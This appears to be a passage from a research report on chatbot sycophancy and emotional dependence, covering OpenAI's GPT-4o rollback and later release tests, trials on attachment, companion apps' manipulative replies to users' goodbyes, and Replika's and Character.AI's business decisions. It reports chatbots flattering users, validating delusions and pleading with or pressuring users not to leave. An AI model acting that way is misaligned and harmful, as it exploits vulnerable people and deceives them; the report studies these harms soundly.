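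OpenAI could have restored a version older than GG, but it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. By that account, keeping GG was not an override, because OpenAI based the decision on the model's abilities rather than its popularity. The decision still left hundreds of millions of people with a model that the chief executive had called too sycophantic, and GG remained the default until OpenAI released GPT‑5 in August 2025.

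OpenAI withdrew HH after less than a week, but the problem lasted all summer. The Times found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Its article does not match each case to a version of the model, but it describes ChatGPT as endlessly agreeable with some users throughout the spring and summer.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives some idea of how much flattery remained after the rollback. On a new sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT‑4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT‑5 chat model scored 0.052. OpenAI did not include a score for HH, the withdrawn version, so the comparison can't show how much the rollback reduced sycophancy.

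### What OpenAI promised

On 2 May OpenAI announced that it would:

- treat problems of behaviour, including personality, deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch
- add a sycophancy test to its release process
- give more weight to vibe checks and other hands-on testing
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
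- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

The first promise was the most important because it addressed the decision that had gone wrong. OpenAI committed to blocking launches on the basis of indirect measurements or experts' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". In its earlier statement, it had also promised to change how it used feedback to favour long-term satisfaction.

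### What later releases show

OpenAI soon kept its promise to measure sycophancy. When training GPT‑5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. A model can learn to score well while still being sycophantic, so results from real conversations are a useful second check. In early A/B tests, GPT‑5 gave sycophantic answers 69 per cent less often than the latest GPT‑4o among free users and 75 per cent less often among paying users. OpenAI called these figures preliminary.

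The company also announced small changes more openly. When it made GPT‑5 warmer later that August, it told users to expect touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, reproduces the notice, which contained no test scores. The user who started the thread was already complaining that "Great question!" had begun appearing in answers.

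In October 2025 OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who showed signs of psychosis or mania, and then made them part of its standard checks before a release. Most later scores for these tests are the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's safety policies.

| Release | Published result |
|---|---|
| GPT‑5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Slightly worse than the October model on emotional reliance and mental health, but better than the August model |
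| GPT‑5.5 Instant, May 2026 | 96.5% on emotional reliance, against 98.7% for GPT‑5.3 Instant; not a statistically significant difference |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 90.1% on self-harm, against 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model; a statistically significant difference |
| GPT‑6 Astra, September 2026 | Better than GPT‑5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm |

OpenAI released GPT‑5.1 even though its tests had found that GPT‑5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported this decline both in stored test conversations and in early trials with real users, although the company had little statistical confidence in the trial result. On mental health, the model did slightly worse in the stored conversations and slightly better in the trials, though the improvement was uncertain. Mowshowitz's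 *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* also complained of flattery ("glazing" is slang for excessive praise).

No published evidence shows that a user-growth goal was the deciding factor in the launch of GPT‑5.1 Instant, although the timing gives reason to suspect it. In October, Turley had told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users, and had linked to a memo whose goals included a 5 per cent rise in daily active users by the end of the year. GPT‑5.1 Instant was more conversational than the model it replaced. The decline was small, and OpenAI may have judged that other improvements, such as better instruction following, outweighed it.

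The decline in GPT‑5.6 Sol was larger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for that August's ChatGPT update, describes simulated users who steered long conversations towards self-harm. About 9.9 per cent of the model's messages broke OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI designed these conversations to be difficult, and ordinary conversations go wrong far less often. It launched the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable answers in its online tests, and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

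As in the decision on HH, a favourable test with real users outweighed a warning from another source. But OpenAI's online tests in 2026 looked for harmful answers, whereas the reported results for HH were about what users liked and how often they returned. OpenAI had much better reason to trust a test that looked for harm. The GPT‑5.6 models also made fewer factual errors and gave better health advice, so users stood to gain from the release.

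Online tests are nevertheless weak at detecting rare harms, as OpenAI acknowledged when it released GPT‑5.1. If one conversation in 20,000 went badly, a test covering 100,000 conversations would be expected to include about five bad ones. If a new model raised the rate by 40 per cent, the expected number would be seven, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Sycophancy in OpenAI's models has become harder to track. The safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no sycophancy score, and neither does the list of tests for the August 2026 models. OpenAI may still run such a test privately, but outsiders can't compare these models with GPT-5 on the fault that led to the April 2025 withdrawal.

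With GPT‑6 Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it widely. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) presents these tests as protection against harmful cyber actions, so they are not evidence that an objection to a chatbot's personality can stop a release. Such evidence would be hard to find because companies seldom publish system cards for models they decide not to launch.

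### Override or measurement failure

If launching HH was an override, the safeguard OpenAI dropped was holding HH back until someone had dealt with the testers' concerns. OpenAI's own account largely supports calling it an override. The company considered withholding the update because of the testers' warning, but launched it because users had reacted well. If those reactions had been neutral, OpenAI would have had much less reason to release HH rather than release another candidate or keep GG.

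Among outside observers, Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* goes further and states that managers approved HH to prioritise engagement. The Times article it summarises reports that performance metrics took priority, but not what the managers hoped to gain.

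The objection to the launch was mild, which counts against calling it an override. Neither account reports that Model Behavior asked OpenAI to stop the launch, and a vibe check had no formal power to block one. HH had also done well on the safety tests that OpenAI did run. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of HH counts against an override too, but less than it first appears to, because by Sunday the company was facing public ridicule and might have lost more users by keeping HH than by removing it.

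Alternatively, OpenAI may have failed to measure the fault. Adler, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, wrote that the company had not run the right tests and so did not know that its model was not behaving as the company intended. On this view, managers sincerely took users' approval as evidence of quality and gave it more weight than a vague feeling among a few specialists. They reversed the decision within days of getting better evidence. OpenAI was already working on tests for sycophancy, which fell sharply in GPT‑5 once the company measured it and trained against it.

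Defenders of this reading have to explain why OpenAI had no test for flattery. The Model Spec prohibited the behaviour, a competitor had been testing for it for years, and staff had discussed the risk. Schechner and colleagues reported that employees had also warned that heavy use of user signals could make the model unsafe. OpenAI had been tracking ChatGPT's usage by the hour since 2023, which suggests that it had put more effort into measuring popularity than flattery. The lack of a test is not itself an override, but the same incentives can cause it.

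The launch is better classed as an override than as a simple oversight, because OpenAI's managers had a warning, though a vague one, and users' approval outweighed the judgement of the staff whose job was to assess the model's behaviour. The missing test helps to explain why that judgement carried so little weight. The case for an override would be much stronger if Slack messages showed that managers knew the Model Behavior team considered HH sycophantic, and much weaker if they showed that the team had been content to launch.

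## Emotional dependence on chatbots

A person is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for comfort or company in a way that they find hard to reduce and that harms other parts of their life. Some of OpenAI's testers disliked HH because it tried too hard to keep conversations going. Most people can close the app when a chatbot does this, but some come to need its company.

### Attachment, habit and dependence

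Frequent use alone does not meet this definition. A novelist might discuss her plot with ChatGPT for three hours a day and stop without difficulty when the book is finished. A habit such as wishing a chatbot good night can be hard to break but harmless.

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) sets four criteria for a bond with an artificial agent: it lasts, the person tries to stay in contact, separation distresses them, and the relationship matters to them. Most people would meet all four with a close friend, so attachment is not a problem in itself. It becomes dependence when someone can't cut back and their sleep, work or relationships suffer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes a similar distinction, defining emotional reliance by signs of "exclusive attachment to the model at the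 expense of real-world relationships", well-being or obligations.

Some cases are hard to classify. A housebound widower whose nightly conversations with a chatbot ease his loneliness would miss them badly, but that doesn't make him dependent, since he would also miss the radio. He is probably dependent if he has stopped answering his daughter's calls because he prefers the chatbot, but if it fills hours he would otherwise spend alone, it is helping him. The harm can be hard to see because it may be that he never does something he otherwise would have, such as joining a club.

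Grief over a withdrawn model is good evidence of attachment but weak evidence of dependence. When OpenAI replaced GPT‑4o with GPT‑5 in August 2025, some users felt they had lost a friend. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) sorted Japanese and English posts about the change and put dependency and attachment in the same category. A post about the pain of losing the old model could fall into that category whether the user recovered within days or stopped going to work.

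A teenager who confides only in a chatbot may have withdrawn from her friends, or may never have had anyone to tell. She might also use the chatbot to rehearse what she later says to a school counsellor. Confiding in fewer people over time and coping poorly without the chatbot are better signs of dependence. Most of the larger studies recruited adults, so they offer little guidance on teenagers, although *Living with AI Companions* cites a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion.

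### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI first studied its users' emotional well-being after demonstrating a more expressive voice for ChatGPT in May 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that outside testers with early access told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when testing ended. That autumn, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a month-long trial.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that 981 people completed. The researchers asked participants to use GPT‑4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and to personal topics, such as what the participant was most grateful for, impersonal topics, or a free choice, making nine groups.

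Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence and problematic use. The dependence questionnaire covered distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The problematic use questionnaire covered compulsive use and the harm it causes. The definition of dependence used here draws on both.

| Comparison | Randomly assigned? | Main result |
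|---|---|---|
| Voice against text | Yes | For the same time spent, voice users were less lonely and less dependent |
| Personal topics against free choice | Yes | For the same time spent, those given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent |
| Heavy use against light use | No | Heavy users were lonelier, saw less of other people, and had more dependence and problematic use |
| End of the month against the start | No | Participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised less |

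Even the results for voice and topic are not purely randomised comparisons, because they adjust for time spent with the chatbot, which the assigned version affected. Participants averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so comparing people who spent the same amount of time means comparing groups no longer formed purely by chance. About 61 per cent of the 2,539 recruits did not complete the study, which could also have made the remaining groups less alike.

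The link between heavy use and worse outcomes is weaker evidence of cause, since participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum. Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's earlier scores, but that can't account for everything that happened during the month. For example, a man whose girlfriend left him in the second week might have become lonelier and so talked to ChatGPT more. The change over the month is also hard to interpret because the trial had no group without a chatbot, and the holidays or the season could have affected everyone.

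Most participants showed little dependence, with an average score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after one week. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) divided the same participants into tenths by total use. In the heaviest-using groups, dependence and problematic use rose significantly and contact with other people fell. Participants in the top tenth had most often been assigned the engaging voice with a free choice of topic. Yet Fang and colleagues found less dependence with that voice than with text for the same time spent, so the version people used longest was not necessarily the most harmful per minute.

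The four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence about the effect of a chatbot's manner, because the researchers varied its warmth directly. Warm versions made people about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. When people discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot, roughly one additional person in every 11 wanted it more while liking it less. The effects were strongest at moderate warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was closer to that level than to the extremes. At the end of the month, 44 per cent of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot rather than just leave.

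The two trials seem to disagree about personal conversation. In the American trial, Fang and colleagues found that it lowered dependence, while in the British trial emotional topics raised reliance by about 9 points. But the British measure of reliance included following the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, both of which can be healthy. The control groups also differed, since the British one discussed politics and the American one could talk about anything.

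### What OpenAI found among its own users

Phang and colleagues also ran an observational study of ordinary ChatGPT use. Automated classifiers checked more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection or requests for support, so nobody had to read the conversations. The researchers focused on about 6,000 heavy users of the new voice mode and followed them for up to three months.

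Even in this group, a minority of users had most of the emotional conversations. Most users showed most of the signs in fewer than 1 per cent of their conversations, if at all. The top tenth of users on any given sign showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. Over time, the emotional content of conversations stayed level or declined for most users but increased for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the model or events in these people's lives had caused the increase.

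A survey of 4,076 voice users found only modest differences between heavy users and a random sample. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did, and changes to its voice or personality distressed them slightly more. OpenAI offered the survey only on its website, but voice mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey may have missed some of the most attached users.

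### Confiding in companion apps

Most participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial had never used a companion app. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters, partners or mentors. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the research in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. About 12 per cent of the Character.AI users said companionship was their main reason for using the app, but 51 per cent described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

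People who used the app mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, and the gap was wider among those more willing to disclose personal information. Greater disclosure was associated with lower reported well-being among companionship users (regression coefficient −0.30) and slightly higher reported well-being among other users (0.08).

Among non-companionship users, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being, with a coefficient of 0.30. For companionship users the coefficient was 0.31 lower, or almost exactly zero, so the most intensive users in this group had about the same well-being as the lightest.

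Both patterns rest on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main purpose. Neither pattern was statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots, although well-being was still lower among companionship users. The chats that 237 people shared also give a reason to doubt that disclosure caused the harm. About 61 per cent of conversations with high disclosure involved emotional distress and 18 per cent involved suicidal thoughts, so many of these people may have confided because they were already in trouble.

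Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers suspect disclosure helps less with chatbots because a chatbot can't share anything personal in return. That is plausible, but a single survey cannot test it. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests a causal effect in its title, which the survey cannot establish either. People with few close friends were more likely to seek companionship from the app, and the researchers found no sign that doing so made up for the lower well-being associated with having few friends.

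*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 439 Character.AI users again after about a year. Those who initially used the app most intensively were more likely to use it for companionship later. People who were still heavily engaged a year on spent less time with others in person, which mostly explained their slightly lower well-being. But the follow-up survey measured chatbot use and in-person time at the same moment, so it can't show which changed first.

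### Evidence that chatbots help

Chatbots comfort some people. *Living with AI Companions* cites five earlier studies suggesting that companions can reduce loneliness, provide emotional support or help users feel heard. In the British trial, warm chatbots improved people's mood immediately after a conversation more than cool ones did, although the advantage shrank over the month. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum. About 20 per cent of posts about using ChatGPT as a therapist also told a personal story of its benefits, compared with 1.8 per cent of all posts. People who found it useless may not have posted.

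People can feel relief after a conversation with a chatbot and still see no improvement, or even harm, over a longer period. The British trial found no lasting benefit from warmth, and participants who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. This may be because discussing politics was mildly good for people, since those who discussed emotional topics did no worse than a separate group that used the chatbot only once. The Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) concludes that chatbots won't cure loneliness. The evidence supports that conclusion better than the claim that chatbots usually cause loneliness.

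### How many people are affected

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares came to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, though some people may be in both groups. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in 2026. At the same rates, the groups would number 840,000 and 1.8 million, but the rates may have changed.

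Such rare signs are hard to count. Suppose a detector flags 700 people in a million, or 0.07 per cent. If it wrongly flags one healthy person in 2,000, about 500 of the 700 are false alarms. If it also misses half of the real cases, the true total is about 400. OpenAI warned that small changes in its method could substantially alter the estimates. The figures also cover only one week at a time, so the number of people affected over a year could be much larger.

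Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, citing studies suggesting that 5 to 15 per cent of people are prone to delusional thinking and so could be especially vulnerable to constant validation. That estimate covers people who might be at risk, while OpenAI counted those whose messages already showed signs of trouble. Most people prone to delusions will never have a crisis over a chatbot, but a company that looks only for visible emergencies will miss people whose beliefs are gradually becoming stranger.

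OpenAI also did its analysis after releasing GPT‑5, which was less validating than GPT‑4o, so the rates could have been higher that spring. Neither figure measures ChatGPT's effect, because some of these people would have been ill even without it.

Estimates of attachment vary even more with the definition. In the British trial, 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That share is about 150 times OpenAI's figure for heightened attachment. The trial picked up small trends in questionnaire answers, whereas OpenAI looked for signs in what users wrote. OpenAI's method could easily miss someone who spends all night asking ChatGPT for practical advice. Among heavy users in the American trial, impersonal topics were more strongly linked with dependence than a free choice of topic.

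### An early warning on Reddit

Dai and colleagues tested whether anyone could have noticed the growth in emotional use sooner. Posts about attachment to ChatGPT rose from 0.6 per cent of the forum's posts in January 2023 to a peak of 3.8 per cent in April 2025. Posts about therapy rose from 0.7 to 3 per cent by November 2025. Both began to climb around the release of GPT‑4o in May 2024, but OpenAI had introduced memory the month before, so the timing does not prove that GPT‑4o was responsible.

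The researchers then simulated daily monitoring, using only the posts available by each day. A program identifies recurring themes in earlier posts and tracks how strongly or how often each one appears. A statistical test raises an alert when a theme has grown by more than 5 per cent, and limits the chance of a false alarm to 10 per cent however long the monitoring continues. The earliest alert for therapy came on 29 October 2024, about six months before OpenAI withdrew HH.

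The monitor benefited somewhat from hindsight, because the researchers chose to track therapy after learning that it had become important. When it used only themes learned from early 2023, it raised no alert. OpenAI also already knew that emotional reliance was possible. Its August 2024 system card for GPT‑4o discussed the risk, and its study with MIT was under way that autumn. But the forum could have given the company evidence that emotional use was growing among ordinary customers, which a warning about a possible risk does not provide.

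The forum also shows that attached users react strongly when a product changes. In the week after GPT‑5's release, at least 30 per cent of 1,332 complaints about it involved emotional use. OpenAI's research had classified only 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages as about companionship or social and emotional issues. Posts and messages aren't directly comparable, but a company that makes its chatbot less affectionate can evidently expect far more protest than the share of such messages suggests.

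### Why averages hide the harm

Harm to a small group of heavy users barely changes the average well-being of all users, even though the group may account for much of the product's use. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 daily users, and 990 of them use it for ten minutes a day and rate their lives 7 out of 10. The other ten are dependent on it, use it for three hours a day and rate their lives 4. A safeguard cuts their use to one hour a day and raises their rating to 6.

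| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Daily active users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average minutes per user | 11.7 | 10.5 |
| Average well-being, all users | 6.97 | 6.99 |
| Average well-being, dependent users | 4 | 6 |

In this invented example, a very successful safeguard can look like a failure because average time falls by 10 per cent, while the improvement in average well-being is too small for an ordinary survey to detect. A company that judges the change by daily active users sees no loss unless the ten people leave altogether. If it charges a flat subscription, it also saves computing costs, whereas a companion app that charges for extra messages could lose some of its highest-spending customers.

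Studying the heaviest users separately would reveal the problem, and Phang and colleagues recommended studying such groups as well as the average user. OpenAI published their results in March 2025 but had not yet added emotional reliance to its release checks when it launched HH a month later.

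## Companion apps and characters as businesses

The commercial argument for safety is hardest to make for companion apps, because attachment is what their users pay for. People can become attached to a general assistant too, but OpenAI can make ChatGPT less flattering and still sell help with letters and spreadsheets. If a companion app makes its characters less affectionate, or has them suggest that a lonely subscriber call a friend instead, it takes away part of what the subscriber bought.

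The revenue lost to a safeguard, F in the earlier formula, can therefore be a large share of the company's income. Suppose an assistant and a companion app each have 100,000 subscribers paying $10 a month, and each company makes its chatbot less affectionate. The assistant's company loses $20,000 a month if 2 per cent of its subscribers cancel, while the companion's company loses $400,000 if 40 per cent do. In this invented example, the same risk of lawsuits might justify the change for the first company but not for the second.

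Some safeguards cost a companion app much less. It can keep children away from sexual content, or direct a suicidal user to a helpline, without changing what most adults pay for. It could also sell a warm character that never tries to stop people from logging off.

### What companion apps earn

Companion apps have many users but earn little compared with general assistants. Appfigures, a firm that tracks app stores, estimated in August 2025 that they had been downloaded 220 million times and would take in about $120 million that year. That is less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's revenue for 2025, although the estimate covers only spending through app stores. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) names Lovey Dovey, an app of romantic characters aimed at women, as the highest earner of 2025. Google's app store rates it suitable for teenagers.

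Enjoy-AI Town, a newer product that combines AI characters with a life-simulation game, earns money very directly from closeness. Players buy coins for food and gifts that affect how intimate they are with a character, and hearts for story chapters and the main interactions. A subscription makes relationships progress faster. The app took in $3.01 million in the 30 days to 28 November 2026, nearly five times as much as in the previous 30 days, according to 虎嗅网's *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026). Downloads rose by only 74 per cent, so most of the growth came from higher spending per download. Some of that spending was probably for the game, which also offers careers, houses and pets.

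### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

A user who says goodbye has told the chatbot plainly that they want to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 12 and 23 per cent included a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations.

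The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT‑4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a character before sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified 200 replies from each app. They judged 59 per cent of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57 per cent of Talkie's, 31 per cent of Replika's, 26.5 per cent of Character.AI's and 13.5 per cent of Chai's. Flourish, a well-being app, had none. The average for the other five was 37.4 per cent, although the paper's abstract gives 43 per cent. The abstract also calls the 1,200 goodbyes "real farewells", but no human users took part in this test.

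Three experiments then measured the effect on 3,458 adults, after exclusions, slightly more than the 3,300 in the abstract. In the first, 1,161 people talked to a GPT‑4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye chosen from a short list. Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of five tactics, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, set in a fictional app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

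| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
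| Hint of something to come ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

A sixth tactic, in which the character ignored the goodbye, made up 3 per cent of the manipulative replies, and the researchers did not test it on people. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

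The best-known result is that manipulative goodbyes increased engagement by up to 14 times. This figure is for the number of messages people sent after the chatbot hinted at something to come, and it is so large partly because they sent almost none after a neutral goodbye. The same tactic increased time in the chat about sixfold, but only to a little over a minute and a half. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, so the participants hadn't decided for themselves to leave.

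They stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. The extra messages would all count as engagement in a usage report, but about 75 per cent of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent replied politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot that they would be back.

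The middle experiment, with 1,160 people, compared conversations of 5 and 15 minutes. The hint worked equally well after both, so its effect does not seem to depend on an established relationship. None of the experiments tested the effect of pleas to stay from a character that someone has known for a year.

These results support only part of the commercial argument. The crudest tactics seem risky for a company. After the reply about restraint, people were much more likely to say they would quit or warn others, and their agreement that the company deserved to be sued rose from 17 to 37 out of 100. But the hint kept people longest and did not measurably increase any of these risks. A company that feared only complaints and lawsuits would therefore have good reason to remove the threats but keep the hints. However, people were reacting to a single message, and they might tire of a companion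 that kept hinting it had more to tell them.

### Whether the companies intended it

The apps earn more when people stay, but the study by De Freitas and colleagues cannot show that anyone at the companies asked for chatbots that try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. It leaves open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions or from training, and whether designers know how common it is.

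The manipulative replies may instead come from imitating fiction, without any commercial purpose. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI host huge numbers of characters, many of them written by users, and a model playing a jealous boyfriend could copy the many lovers in novels and television dramas who plead with each other not to go. The most effective tactic was only the fourth most common, which would be odd if the companies had been tuning their goodbyes to keep people talking. Chai, which had published its method of choosing replies for engagement, also had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five companies that had any.

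Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and at the time it sold no premium extras. The comparison can't show whether the app lets people leave because of the company's purpose, its source of income or its instructions to the model.

Even if the behaviour was accidental, the companies could have found it by running the same test, which took 200 short conversations per app. The study does not show that staff proposed a fix and managers rejected it, so it is not evidence of an override. Replika told Wired that its product lets users log off easily and encourages breaks, and that it would review the paper's methods. Character.AI said it had not yet reviewed the study.

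### Replika removes erotic role-play

Replika, which Luka launched in 2017, gives each user a single companion that learns about them over time. It was an early customer of OpenAI, whose staff debated in 2020 whether a companion app should have access to its models. The debate ended with the two companies parting ways. Replika carried on with other models, so OpenAI's caution did little to limit the product.

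By early 2023 Replika was selling romantic relationships, including erotic role-play, to subscribers who paid about $70 a year. Eugenia Kuyda, chief executive of Replika's maker, Luka, told Reuters that the app had about 250,000 paying subscribers, or up to $17.5 million a year in revenue at that price. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. At about the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play for everyone, and users began receiving rejections to advances that had drawn welcoming replies the week before.

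Many users reacted as if someone had died or left them, and moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted links to suicide-prevention services. In late March, Kuyda restored the old version, but only for people who had joined before 1 February. She wrote that the only way to make up for their loss was to give them their partners back exactly as they had been.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues studied the episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). After the change, many users felt their companion had become a different being. Those who felt this most strongly mourned more and thought less of the new version. In further experiments, users of companion apps reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and said they would mourn it more than various other products.

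Kuyda's reversal weakened a safeguard after customers protested, but it is hard to classify as an override. Suddenly removing the feature had hurt people, which gave her a reason to restore it regardless of usage. She did not offer erotic role-play to new customers, which would have made sense if revenue had been her only aim. But losing existing subscribers would have cost Luka the most. Either motive would explain the decision, and Luka has published no retention figures that could help distinguish between them.

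The episode also shows why the timing of a safeguard matters. A limit on romantic attachment at launch disappoints some customers, but adding it a year later is more painful for users and more expensive for the company, because it takes a partner away from people who have come to rely on one.

### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI opened to the public in 2022 and let people write their own characters and talk to them for as long as they liked. According to Public Citizen, the company marketed them as "AI that feels alive". In 2025 it had 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 80 minutes a day with its characters. The Decoder's figures place this below TikTok (95 minutes) and YouTube (84) but above Instagram (70). Public Citizen, however, gives a figure as high as 93 minutes for Character.AI, 18 minutes more than for TikTok.

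Many of Character.AI's users were children, and the app accepted anyone aged 13 or over. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Harrison Dupré (2026) describes the company's approach to safety as deeply reactive. In late 2024 she and her colleagues found many characters devoted to suicide, including one that discouraged them from contacting a helpline. Common Sense Media, a group that rates products for children, concluded that nobody under 18 should use the app, because its characters were designed to create emotional bonds and lacked effective protections.

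Character.AI first gave under-18s a separate model and added warnings about excessive use. In October 2025, facing several lawsuits, it announced it would end open-ended chat for them, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*. The restriction, phased in over several months, removed the company's main product for these users.

The company's bankruptcy a year later made unusually detailed figures public. Most come from a sworn declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams, summarised in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). The computing costs come from *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays 404 Media's reporting on the same declaration.

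| Measure | Earlier figure | Figure in the 2026 declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 20 million (2025) | 12 million |
| Average time per active user | 80 minutes a day (2025) | 120 minutes a day |
| Monthly subscription revenue | $0.6 million (January 2024) | $2.8 million (August) |
| Monthly advertising revenue | $0.5 million (July 2025) | $2.5 million (August) |
| Monthly computing costs | $13.8 million (2024) | $7.0 million (average, January to August) |

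These figures suggest, but don't establish, that the app lost users after it restricted minors. Adams did not say whether his figures for users and time predate the restriction. If they date from after it, the average time might be longer only because lighter users had left.

Character.AI's monthly revenue reached its highest level, $5.3 million, in August 2026, well after the restriction began. The company had introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, and it was spending more on marketing, so it might have earned even more if minors had still been chatting. But it evidently could increase its revenue without their conversations. Teenagers probably bought fewer subscriptions than adults, so the restriction would have cost the company less than the loss of users suggests.

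Long sessions were never profitable. Based on 12 million monthly users, August's revenue was about 44 cents per user, while computing alone cost about 58 cents. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month even after it cut computing costs by using cheaper chips and adapting openly available models instead of developing its own. Extreme engagement attracted investors, who valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, but it also raised the cost of serving users, most of whom paid nothing.

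Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In its statement to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". According to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, the company acknowledged in its filings that legal costs had contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them. The collapse is therefore poor evidence that harming users ruins a company. But the company's banker said legal risk had deterred bidders, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*.

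At an auction the company announced on 2 December, a new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the app with a bid of just over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. The court has yet to approve either deal, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. The buyer intends to keep the app running but will not receive the accounts of under-18s, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). State attorneys general, who objected to the sale, claim that minors hold 2.1 million of the 21 million American accounts, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Adams said users' safety had remained a priority throughout the sale.

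### Meta's rules for its characters

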